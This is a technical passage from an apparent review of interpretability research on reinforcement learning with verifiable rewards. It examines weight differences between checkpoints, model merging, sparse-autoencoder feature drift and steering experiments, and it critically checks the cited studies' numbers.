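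Zhang and colleagues tested how well the base model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, predicts where the two models differ. They marked the 10% of positions with the largest difference between the models' probabilities. A randomly chosen marked position has higher entropy than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 95% of the time. Entropy can therefore help locate these positions, but the base model still has to choose the right token there. High entropy also isn't valuable in itself. Huang and colleagues found that a general bonus for entropy during training also promoted irrelevant words such as "cost", and that performance collapsed sooner with the bonus than without it.

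Although the base model writes 96% of the hybrid's tokens, RLVR may add more than this share suggests, because the RL model processes the whole text at every step and uses its entire network to choose the rest. The "Wait" before the overlap check could come from a strengthened habit of checking or from a new circuit that detects possible double counting. The experiment doesn't show which, but researchers can use it to look for the difference at the positions where the two models, given exactly the same text, give the highest probability to different tokens.

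## Comparing the weights before and after training

If two models predict different next tokens given the same text, the difference must come from their weights. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other without prompts, samples or a grader. The result captures nearly everything that training changed, but it is billions of small numbers, and researchers have disagreed even about how many are zero.

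### Subtracting two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Most weights belong to matrices, several in each layer, and each matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. For each matrix, the investigator computes

ΔW = W after RLVR − W before RLVR

The earlier checkpoint must be the model the RLVR run started from. DeepScaleR-1.5B, for example, was trained with RL from a distilled model that DeepSeek-AI had made from a Qwen model. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the distillation had already changed about 97% of the Qwen weights. Subtracting the Qwen checkpoint from DeepScaleR would therefore mostly measure the effects of distillation.

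Researchers usually measure the share of weights that changed, how the changes are spread over the layers, the rank of the weight change ΔW, and the angle between ΔW and the principal directions of the original weights W. Rank is the number of linearly independent rows in a matrix, so in a rank-1 matrix every row is a multiple of one row.

Principal directions are the directions that a matrix amplifies most. Take this small matrix, with a semicolon between its rows:

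W = [4, 0; 0, 1]

A matrix that turns the input (1, 0) into (4, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged has amplification factors of 4 and 1, called singular values. Its principal direction is (1, 0), the one it amplifies most. Singular value decomposition finds these directions and factors for any matrix. Weight matrices in real models have thousands of directions, so researchers take the k with the largest factors.

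Two changes of the same size can affect the principal direction very differently. Raising the 1 to 1.3 doesn't affect it, while replacing each of the two zeros with 0.3 turns it by about 5.7 degrees.

### How many weights change

The best-known result is that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* after comparing ten released models with their starting points. Six of the ten were trained on preference data, so the range isn't specific to RLVR, but it includes R1-Zero, in which 14% of the weights changed. SFT changed 85–94% of the weights in the models they checked.

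The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. The exception was the normalization layers, which rescale activations and hardly changed. In the four models where Mukherjee and colleagues measured rank, the rank of ΔW averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible.

The researchers also repeated the training from the same starting model, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. In a run on mathematics, the second model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the first, and the two models' weights were almost identical. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning works by changing a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged.

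That conclusion depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. For a weight near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so a change of less than about 0.00006 is lost to rounding. For a weight near 0.0002, the gap is only about 0.000001.

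At a typical RLVR learning rate of 0.000001, the usual optimizers move a weight by very roughly that amount per step. A weight of 0.02 may need 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.0002 can change after one. Under the fixed tolerance, however, the smaller weight counts as unchanged until it has moved by 5%.

Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as changed if its stored value differed at all. By this count, RLVR changed between 8% and 64% of the weights in the 12 models they checked, and SFT between 81% and 99%. The share was 46% for DeepScaleR. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) got 23% for the same model in *Sparsity Curse*, using the fixed tolerance.

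Even the exact count misses changes that rounding removed. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough for these changes to be stored, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights with 32 bits removed most of it, without improving performance. So many of the "untouched" weights had probably changed slightly. Rounding may also explain why few changes are visible in the normalization layers. Their weights are often close to 1, where a change has to be thousands of times larger than one training step to be visible.

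But rounding can't explain why different runs visibly change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same distilled model, using different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In the matrices of one layer, this ratio averaged 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns, and in a separate run the stripes appeared early and stayed in place.

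### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain this pattern with three "gates". One is a limit on how far a single update can move the model's output probabilities. Clipping produces such a limit even in runs without a KL penalty. For a small change Δ in the weights, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Suppose there are only two weights, with sensitivities of 100 and 1, and the limit on the change in output is 0.005. If only one weight changes, the more sensitive one can move by at most 0.01 and the other by at most 0.1. The limit therefore allows larger changes to weights that affect the output less.

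Another gate is the geometry that pretraining has given the weights. A small change can't turn the principal directions far, because

sin(angle) ≤ size of ΔW / gap

Here the size of ΔW is the most it amplifies any input, and the gap is the difference between the smallest principal singular value and the next one down. For the matrix above, a change of size 0.3 with a gap of 3 gives a limit of 0.1, or about 5.7 degrees, which is almost exactly the turn produced by replacing the zeros. By the same argument, each singular value changes by at most the size of ΔW.

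These bounds hold for any small update, including one from SFT, and many small updates can add up to a large one. Zhu and colleagues make a more distinctive claim about RLVR, that it tends to avoid the principal directions because the model's output is especially sensitive to changes there. Measuring this sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation. As a stand-in, they rebuilt each matrix from its top k directions alone and called the largest entries of the result its principal weights. They cite earlier experiments in which disturbing these weights sharply reduced reasoning performance.

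The last gate, rounding, hides small changes, so a tendency to move some weights more than others looks like a sharp division between changed and unchanged weights.

As the theory predicts, visible changes fell on principal weights less often than chance and on small weights more often. Rounding would produce some of this by itself, since a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes. Zhu and colleagues got better evidence by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times, first updating all the weights in its matrices, then only the principal half, then only the other half. The average scores on four mathematics benchmarks were 57.4%, 53.8% and 55.4% respectively after 320 steps, and 58.6%, 55.4% and 56.9% after 500. Training the non-principal half worked better than training the principal half, but training only the principal half still came within four points of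 full training.

### The comparison with SFT

The clearest comparison uses two models that started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar mathematics scores, one through SFT and one through RLVR. SFT changed 81% of the weights and RLVR 32%. SFT also rotated the principal directions much further and changed the singular values more. Zhu and colleagues saw the same small rotations as in the RLVR model in models trained with reinforcement learning to search the web or fix software, and in models trained on preferences.

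The difference seems to depend largely on whether the model wrote the training text itself. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers changed only about 9% of its weights, while preference training on text unlike the model's own changed about 92%. A model already gives its own answers fairly high probability, so learning from them requires smaller changes. The KL penalty made almost no difference, since 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

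Investigators therefore can't infer that a model was trained with a verifier just because its update is sparse. They also need to check learning rates before comparing released models, because a higher rate alone can make an RLVR update look dense.

### Scrambling the weights without changing the model

To test whether the pretrained weights determine where the changes appear, Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. In an attention head, a value matrix prepares the information that the head will move, and an output matrix writes it into the residual stream. The researchers rotated the numbers passing between these two matrices and adjusted the output matrix to cancel the rotation. In one layer, they also shuffled the order of the heads. These edits changed the model's individual weights but did not change its outputs.

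They then trained the scrambled model with RLVR and compared the set of weights that changed with the set that changed in an ordinary run. In the layers that had not been scrambled, the two sets overlapped as much as those from two ordinary runs. In the scrambled layers, the overlap fell to chance level.

Zhu and colleagues take this as strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the updates. It shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged and isn't fixed by the architecture, but it is weaker evidence for the role of principal directions in particular. The rotation keeps the singular values but redistributes them over the individual weights, so it also changes which weights are small and therefore easy to change visibly. With shuffled heads, training could have changed the same head as before, and the change would still have counted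 as a mismatch because the head had moved.

The result is also a reason for caution when looking for mechanisms, because the same training changed different weights in two models that had behaved identically beforehand.

### Random subsets and rank-1 adapters

RLVR can work as well on a small random set of weights as on the whole model, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one special subnetwork. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before each run, they picked 1% of the weights in every matrix at random and froze the rest. They tried 20 random selections, any two of which had only about 1% of their weights in common. Nearly all the runs matched or beat full training on mathematics problems and on sorting names alphabetically.

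The name refers to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", an earlier idea that a network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole if it is found by careful pruning. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that almost any small subset of the weights works for these tasks. Performance held up fairly well when they trained only 0.05% of the weights, but fell sharply at 0.01%. Training the small subsets required learning rates at least 100 times higher than full training, and more of the runs collapsed.

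Their explanation starts from the same limit on the KL divergence. If the model's output depends on only a few directions in the space of all weights, and each direction is spread thinly over many weights, then a large random selection of weights can move the model along all of them. They estimated from the gradients in the sorting task that about 44 directions mattered in the smaller model. This would explain why so many selections work, but it doesn't predict that performance would fall sharply with about 49,000 weights still trainable, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

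These were short runs of 100 to 150 steps on fairly easy tasks. On harder benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that training the 74% of weights their theory recommended gave slightly higher scores, by 0.9 to 1.5 points, than training a random 74%.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts training in a different way. It freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W_new = W + BA

The number of columns in B sets the highest rank the change can have. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA performs as well as full training for reinforcement learning even at small ranks, and Zhu and colleagues note that this includes rank 1.

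This is less surprising given how little information the rewards contain. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million rollouts during its run, so its correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that, with GRPO and moderate batch sizes, raising the adapter's rank past a threshold made the model collapse beyond recovery. The adapter's starting direction may also matter. Zhu and colleagues found that PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that trains along the principal directions, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed sooner at higher learning rates.

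A rank-1 change is enough, yet ordinary training produces changes of nearly full rank. This can happen because rank counts every independent pattern, however faint, and rounding can create new ones. Suppose training makes the rank-1 change [1, 2; 2, 4], in some tiny unit, and rounding removes the smallest entry. The result, [0, 2; 2, 4], has rank 2. A full-rank ΔW therefore doesn't show that the model learned thousands of separate things. The sizes of its singular values are more informative than how many are nonzero.

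### Combining two RL models

Weight changes from different runs can also be added together. In model merging, someone takes two models trained from the same base and combines their updates without further training:

W_merged = W_base + α(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)

With α = ½, this is the plain average of the two models. Wu and colleagues found that sparse updates combine poorly, though one might expect them to rarely interfere with each other. They call this the sparsity curse. Two RL models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.5% and 80.1% on the MATH benchmark, but the averaged model scored 63.0%, below the base model's 71.5%. In contrast, averaging two SFT models that scored 86.8% and 86.2% on GSM8K produced a model that scored 94.2%.

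Part of the loss may come from the format of the answers. In the same experiments, an RL model trained for coding scored 4.8% on GSM8K's grade-school problems but 57.3% on the much harder MATH problems, a gap that is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Merging also didn't always help the SFT models. Two smaller ones scored 40.8% and 57.2% on MATH, and the model made by averaging their weights scored only 45.3%.

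Wu and colleagues also measured the angle between the updates of two RL models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. It was close to 0 in nearly every layer. This is compatible with the finding that different runs tend to change the same weights, because updates to the same weights can have different directions. For example, if one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, +1, +1) and another changes the same four by (+1, −1, +1, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.

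One merging method designed for RL models handles direct conflicts between two training runs separately. Where the runs moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It also randomly drops some of the small changes that only one run made and enlarges the rest. The method raised the MATH score of the merged 7-billion-parameter model from 63.0% to 70.8%, still slightly below the base model's score. In most tests, the merged model did worse than the better of the two models it came from.

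Wu and colleagues suggest that separate training runs reinforce different circuits for the same task. They base this on the angles between the runs' weight updates and on a two-dimensional plot of one layer's activations, but this evidence isn't enough to identify a circuit.

### Why the location of a change doesn't identify a mechanism

Two training runs can strengthen the same mechanism even when they change different weights, their updates are at right angles, and merging them fails. For example, a model with only two weights multiplies its input x by a and then by b, with a = 2 and b = 3, so its output is 6x. One training run doubles a and another doubles b. These updates are at right angles, but both strengthen the same path by the same amount, and both models now output 12x. Merging them doesn't preserve that output, because adding both changes gives 24x and averaging their weights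 gives 13.5x.

Conversely, changes in the same place can have opposite effects. If one run raises the weight a to 4 and another lowers it to 0, a map of changed weights looks the same for both, although the first run strengthened the path and the second shut it off.

Real models allow far more such substitutions, as the experiments with random subsets show. In those experiments, Adewuyi and colleagues chose the location of every change before training began, so the location can't show which computation improved. Even without such restrictions, a list of changed weights doesn't show whether training strengthened a mechanism, repurposed it, or built it. An evenly spread ΔW could include a new attention head or just slight adjustments to hundreds of old ones.

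An investigator can test whether the trained model's gain depends on a particular part of ΔW by restoring the base model's values in one layer or matrix and testing the model again. If the gain disappears, the changes there may have improved a computation in that layer, or they may only have passed on the result of an improvement elsewhere. To tell which, the investigator has to compare the two models' activations on the same text.

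## Tracking which internal features grow and shrink

When two models process the same text, each produces its own activations, with more than a thousand numbers per token even in a small model. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's shows that something changed, but not what the change means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can translate the difference into features that a person can name, such as "end of a solution step". This requires one set of features that applies to both models, which training an SAE on each model separately doesn't provide.

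### One dictionary for every checkpoint

The features an SAE learns, called its dictionary, depend on the random numbers that training starts from, so feature 812 might respond to line breaks in one SAE and to French surnames in another. Matching features by direction instead of by number helps only partly, because two SAEs can divide the same activations differently. One may learn a single feature for line breaks, while the other learns separate features for breaks after an equation and breaks before a conclusion. An investigator who trained one SAE on the base model and another on the RL model could therefore report a new feature even if the two models were identical.

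In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) track features across an RLVR run with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They save checkpoints during the run and train one SAE on pooled activations from the base model and every checkpoint. They then freeze the SAE and encode each checkpoint with it, so a feature's number refers to the same direction throughout the run. An earlier method, SAE Track, instead fine-tunes the SAE from each checkpoint to the next. Du and colleagues argue that this makes it poorly suited to catching features that appear partway through training, because each SAE inherits its features from the previous one.

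With a fixed dictionary, the change in a feature f is a simple subtraction:

drift of f = mean activation of f at the final checkpoint − mean activation of f in the base model

Suppose a feature's activations on four prompts are 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 in the base model, and 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 after training. The means are 0.3 and 0.7, so the drift is +0.4, and the feature has grown. A negative drift would mean it had shrunk.

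Because drift is an average, it can miss a repurposed feature. If a feature's activations on four prompts are 1, 1, 0, 0 before training and 0, 0, 1, 1 afterwards, its drift is zero even though it now responds to the other two prompts.

### What changed in a short run

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics for 600 steps. They compared 13 checkpoints, including the base model. They read the activations at layer 27 of 28, at the last token of each prompt. The SAE had 12,288 features and kept the 32 most active at each reading.

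About ten features changed substantially. The researchers labeled each one by the tokens in the models' answers that activated it most strongly. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of blocks of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that shrank responded to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to the connecting text between steps. When the researchers ranked features by how closely they followed the training reward, instead of by how much they changed, they again found mostly formatting features. One that responded to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward.

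The changes were larger near the output. With a separate shared SAE for each layer, the largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. These sizes are hard to interpret because individual features drifted much more in a comparison of three training runs, up to 0.81 for the operator feature. Du and colleagues say that magnitudes vary with the strength of training, but they don't reconcile the two sets of figures, so the order of the layers is more informative than the values.

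Whether the change counts as small also depends on the measure. The overlap between the features active in the base model and those active at the end of training was 0.716, calculated as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the two sets were the same size, about one in six of the base model's active features were no longer active at the end.

Some of the shrinking may come from the SAE itself. Since it always keeps 32 features, any feature that enters the top 32 pushes another out. A feature for the objects in a problem could fall to zero because formatting features overtook it, even if the model represented those objects as strongly as before. Comparing each feature's scores from before the SAE discards all but the top 32 would test this.

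The features that shrank were more consistent across runs than those that grew. Between a GRPO run and a run with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, the overlap was 0.61 among the most suppressed features and 0.28 among the most strengthened. Across four algorithms, the full lists of feature changes had an average rank correlation of 0.42. So a feature's growth in one run only weakly predicts its growth in another. The general pattern was more consistent, and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters also strengthened features for paragraph breaks and mathematical notation.

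### Steering the base model with the features that grew

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations at layer 27. They graded every answer in two ways. The strict grade counted a correct number only if it was inside the answer tag or box required for the training reward, while the other grade counted it regardless of format. They also measured how often the model used the required tag or box.

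| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-free accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steered at strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Base, steered at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base, steered at strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Base, steered at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| RL model | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering worked best at strength 10, where it reproduced the whole effect of the short run without changing any weights. Steering along random directions produced no such peak. Nearly all of the effect was on format. In one problem about DVDs, the base model reached the correct answer, 7, but didn't put it in the tag. The RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and put the answer in the tag.

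Strict accuracy roughly equals format-free accuracy multiplied by the share of answers in the required format, so the contribution of each can be estimated. If RLVR had changed only the format, strict accuracy would be about 15% (0.275 × 0.533). If it had changed only format-free accuracy, strict accuracy would be about 3% (0.308 × 0.092). The RL model scored 17.5%, so most of the gain came from learning to use the required format.

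According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain, but the published scores give higher figures. Steering raised strict accuracy by 14.2 points and RL raised it by 12.5, a recovery of 114%. For format-free accuracy, the gains were 5.8 and 3.3 points, a recovery of 175%. The test was also small. The confidence intervals match a set of 120 problems, which means that the steered model got 23 right by the strict rule and the RL model got 21. Five fewer correct answers from the steered model would have lowered the recovery to 80%. The steering strength of 10 was also the best of four that the researchers tried on these problems, so a fresh set might show a weaker effect. The data support a looser claim, that steering reproduces most or all of a short RL run's effect on format.

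The choice of grader and steering strength can reverse the conclusion. In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues graded only by the format-free rule and steered too strongly, and concluded that steering was useless or harmful. They also don't report the matching test of removing the same features from the RL model and checking whether strict accuracy falls. Without that test, the evidence that the training works through these features is incomplete.

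### The longer run

About 86% of the growth in the strengthened features happened in the first 50 of the 600 steps. Du and colleagues describe the change as gradual, but they saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, so most of the growth falls between the first two checkpoints. Seeing the order in which features change requires checkpoints much closer together at the start.

The model seemed to stop improving later in the run because the training schedule steadily lowered the learning rate. When the researchers restarted from that plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the model put 98.3% of its answers in the required format, and strict and format-free accuracy both reached 40.8%. The base model's format-free accuracy in the same test was 30.0%. Since the strict and format-free scores were now equal, further improvement would have to come from getting more answers right.

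The 10.8-point rise is the study's best evidence that RLVR improved the model's mathematics as well as its formatting, but it isn't strong evidence. If this test also had 120 problems, the difference is 13 answers, and a simple 95% confidence interval for it barely includes zero. Measured against the longer run, steering at strength 10 recovers only about 40% of the gain in strict accuracy, so the share that steering recovers depends on how long the training lasted.

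A different set of features seems to matter for arithmetic. Du and colleagues selected features that were active in the base model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard mathematics from trivial prompts, grew during training and were prominent late in a solution. Removing this set from the RL model lowered its format-free accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K, and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. The model still wrote orderly solutions, but with wrong numbers. Removing a control set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the arithmetic set had almost no effect on tests of general knowledge or logic.

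RLVR seems to have strengthened these features rather than created them, since the base model already used them in its correct answers. Yet holding them at a high level in the base model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RLVR. This makes sense if the features mark a calculation that earlier layers carry out, because switching on a feature that means "now writing a product" doesn't calculate the product. The features also stayed active throughout the RL model's answers and faded during the base model's, but each model was writing its own answer, so the difference may come from the text.

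Sampling and prompting experiments also suggest that RLVR mostly drew on abilities the model already had. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a related mathematics model had failed before RLVR and solved afterwards, and found that the base version solved each of them within 64 attempts. In another test, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. But on the harder MATH-500, the examples closed only about a third of the gap between the base and RL models. The examples and RLVR changed many of the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

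### What a late layer and the last prompt token favour

The main experiment makes formatting much easier to find than reasoning because it examines layer 27 of 28, just before the output, where activations mostly determine the next token. Any feature that makes a line break or an operator more likely should be prominent there. If RLVR improved a calculation in layer 12, layer 27 might contain only the result of that calculation.

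Measuring at the last token of the prompt has the advantage that both models have processed exactly the same text, but neither has started to answer. The model may already be preparing its opening words and general layout, but there is no reason for a feature that checks a sum or notices a contradiction to be active yet. A feature that matters only in the middle of a solution can therefore double in strength without affecting the drift. The labels and the drift are also mismatched, since the labels come from tokens in the answers and the drift is measured at the end of the prompt.

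Steering at such a late layer also provides little evidence about mechanisms. Adding a direction just before the output can raise the probability of certain tokens in almost any model, whether or not the model normally uses that direction to organise its solutions.

The reward also favoured formatting. It required a tag or box that the base model included in only 9% of its answers, so learning to include it was the quickest way to increase the reward. The same method might find different growing features in a model that already formats its answers correctly. A better test for reasoning would run both models on the same full set of written solutions and measure drift at every token and in several layers.

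### How problem difficulty changes the features

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* comes closer to that design because it examines a middle layer across whole solutions. In its separate training runs, problems were classed as easy if Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved them in all 8 attempts, medium if in some, and hard if in none. The researchers tracked features with a temporal SAE, which is also trained to keep some of its features similar from one token to the next. This suits properties that last for a whole sentence or step.

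This SAE was trained only on the final checkpoint of a run that used all the problems, then frozen, so its dictionary describes the RL model. It may lack features that the base model used and RLVR removed entirely, which makes growth easier to detect than loss.

The study measures a feature by how closely it is tied to a list of words typical of reasoning:

ReasonScore = (the feature's share of all activation on reasoning words) × (how evenly it covers those words, from 0 to 1, raised to a chosen power) − (its share of all activation on other words)

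Suppose a feature accounts for 0.3% of the total activation on reasoning words, spread evenly across those words, and 0.1% elsewhere. Its score is 0.002. If all the other features became a third weaker on reasoning words, its share there would rise to about 0.45% and its score to 0.0035, even though the feature itself hadn't changed. The score also depends on which words count as reasoning words, so a feature that detects a mistake but is active on a number would score low.

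According to the paper's summary, training on easy problems strengthened features for direct answers and basic computation and suppressed those for deliberation. Hard problems strengthened features for complex logic and weakened those for computation. Medium problems strengthened both, which would fit the larger gains from training on them.

The detailed results support the account of easy and medium problems better than that of hard ones. The researchers counted features whose score rose strongly in one kind of training but stayed flat, fell or rose much less in the other two. They found 5 such features for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard. They interpret the large number for hard problems as a sign that the model solves them with mechanisms it doesn't use for easier ones.

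These counts reflect how much each run differs from the others and are not effect sizes. To qualify, a feature had to be in the top 0.5% for growth, a threshold that about 123 features in each run meet however little they grew. Easy and medium problems may strengthen many of the same features, which would then not count as unique to either run. Hard problems give few rewards, so the run trained on them may have drifted more at random, and random drift often produces a steady trend over a few dozen checkpoints.

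The researchers interpreted each feature by calculating which words it makes more likely. They describe five hard-only features that fit advanced reasoning, including one for "implies" and "conclude" and another for "assume" and "denote". They think the other hard-only features are probably statistical artefacts. Easy problems had one clearly interpretable feature of their own, and medium problems had little more. Counting only the interpretable features reduces the ratio of hard-only to easy-only features from 35:4 to about 5:1.

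Other results in the same study contradict the idea that hard problems strengthen logic. Along typical solutions, training on hard problems often weakened reasoning features and strengthened superficial ones, such as those for the word "is", the letters that name points in geometry, and subscripts. In runs that trained on one problem, a feature for verbs such as "substituting" and "simplifying" rose steadily with medium problems (a correlation of 0.79 with the training step) and tended to fall with hard ones (−0.24). A feature for "therefore", "so" and similar words tended to fall with medium problems (−0.47) and rose steadily with hard ones (0.83). These correlations measure how steadily a feature changed, but not by how much.

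The single-problem runs suggest that hard problems produce such mixed results because they differ so much from one another. The model scored 64.0% on MATH-500 before training. Ten runs on ten different easy problems ended between 65.0% and 68.6%, ten on medium problems between 64.6% and 72.0%, and ten on hard problems between 48.0% and 71.4%. The model never earned a reward on three of the hard problems. On the most helpful one, it earned a reward in 43% of rollouts at the start of the run, so the problem probably wasn't very hard and the model had failed all 8 screening attempts by bad luck. Averaging features across the "hard" runs can hide the fact that some strengthened reasoning features and others damaged them.

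The researchers tested these features indirectly, by using them in training, and didn't steer or ablate them. Their modified GRPO gives more weight to tokens that come before large changes in the reasoning features, and ranks rollouts by those features when every rollout has the same reward. It averaged 38.4% over five benchmarks, against 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. But another table lists ordinary training at 37.6%, which would reduce the advantage from 1.7 points to 0.8. Much of the gain comes from AIME 2024, where the new method solved 5 of 30 problems and ordinary training solved 3. A run that used randomly chosen features in the same way would show whether the reasoning features matter.

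The study also identifies 13 features that it considers newly built by RLVR, a stronger claim that requires a search of the base model.

### Stronger and more varied signals between components

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) measured the connections between a model's components, without using an SAE. (They are a different group from the Zhang, Lu and colleagues who ran the experiments with borrowed tokens.) Every attention block or MLP can affect every later one through the residual stream, so each such pair forms a connection, or edge.

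The direct way to measure an edge is to remove it and see how much worse the model predicts a text. Doing this for every edge takes too long, so the researchers used an approximation:

importance of an edge ≈ −(gradient of the prediction error at the receiving component) · (output of the sending component)

The gradient measures how the error would change if the receiving component's input changed slightly. Multiplying it by the sending component's output estimates the effect of removing that output. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give these estimates for every edge.

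The researchers then calculated three numbers. Activation intensity is the average size of the importance scores. Information complexity is the entropy of their distribution, which is higher when the scores are spread over many sizes. Kurtosis is high when a few edges have scores far more extreme than the rest.

They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Only one pair, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and the distilled model it started from, is a clear case of RLVR. The DeepSeekMath and Mistral pairs used neural reward models, and the fourth used DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the AceReason pair, intensity rose by 6–24% across three sets of problems, complexity rose by 10–77%, and kurtosis fell by 10–28%. The other two reinforcement-learning pairs mostly moved the same way, with exceptions. For example, DeepSeekMath's intensity fell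 in three of four measurements on college mathematics. DPO left intensity nearly unchanged but also lowered kurtosis, so a drop in kurtosis isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning engages more internal pathways and makes their use more flexible. They attribute this to the model learning from its own varied rollouts, which activate circuits that SFT on fixed examples left idle. Higher intensity alone can't establish that more pathways are engaged, because intensity is an average, which can rise just as much when a few active edges strengthen as when many idle ones become active. But the fall in kurtosis suggests that the growth wasn't confined to the strongest edges.

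The texts also differed within each pair, because each model was measured on its own answers. The researchers chose problems that both models had solved with answers of roughly similar length, but the wording could still differ. For the AceReason pair, memory limits restricted the measurement to the first 3% and 10% of the average answer length, where changes from RL in how the model opens and lays out an answer would have the most influence.

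They tried to show that the internal changes cause the improvement by training a 3-billion-parameter model at two sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the rollouts more random. Intensity rose more at 0.6 than at 1.0, and accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2% at 0.6 but stalled near 36.5% at 1.0. But temperature affects everything the model learns, so less effective training at 1.0 could have limited both intensity and accuracy without either causing the other. The more varied rollouts also produced the smaller internal change, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

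### Where the three studies conflict

Du and colleagues describe a narrow change in about ten features near the output, while Zhang and colleagues describe a broad change across the whole network. Both can be right, because small adjustments to thousands of edges can combine to change a few features near the output.

The disagreement about the middle layers is harder to resolve. Du's largest drifts at layers 13 and 20 were less than a third of the one at layer 27, yet the study of sample difficulty reports many growing features at layer 16. One reason may be where in the text each study measured, since reasoning features have more to respond to during a solution than at the end of a prompt. Another may be that the difficulty study selects the fastest-growing 0.5% of features, which produces candidates even when all the growth is tiny. The size of the change at layer 16 on shared text would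 settle the disagreement, but neither study reports it.

The labels also conflict. The difficulty study counts words that introduce a conclusion as reasoning when medium problems strengthen them, but treats "therefore" and "so" as filler when hard problems do. Du and colleagues class operators as scaffolding, while the difficulty study treats an equals-sign feature as evidence of direct calculation. One of the difficulty study's 13 supposedly new reasoning features responds to the phrase that announces the final boxed answer, which Du and colleagues would presumably call formatting. Relabelling the features could make either study support the other's conclusion. Ablation is a better guide than a label because removing an arithmetic feature should cause errors in a solution's numbers, while removing a formatting feature should leave them correct.

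### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Du's SAE failed to reconstruct 52% of the variation in the base model's layer 27 activations and 54% in the final model's. Training could therefore have changed this unreconstructed part without any SAE feature growing or shrinking.

The dictionary also depends on the type of SAE. Du and colleagues trained five types on the same activations, then took the strengthened features from each dictionary and looked for their closest matches in the others. Among the three sparse types, the matches had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, which is well above the 0.05 expected by chance but still means the directions were about 73 degrees apart. The broad pattern of more formatting and less content held for all five types, so it is more reliable than a claim about any particular feature.

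Barez and colleagues list several other known failures of SAEs, each of which can distort a comparison between models. Some features are dead, meaning they never activate. Others are near-duplicates, so a single large change may appear as several small ones. In feature splitting, the SAE divides one concept among several features. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. If a feature for "line break before the final answer" absorbs part of a general line-break feature, the general one will seem to shrink as the model writes more final answers, even if the model produces as many line breaks as before. An easy check is to train a second SAE from a different random start, since a real change in the model should appear in both SAEs.

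Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the features present at one layer and one token. It could show that a number from the start of a problem has reached the step that requires it, but not which attention head moved it there.

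## Testing whether reasoning habits were already in the base model

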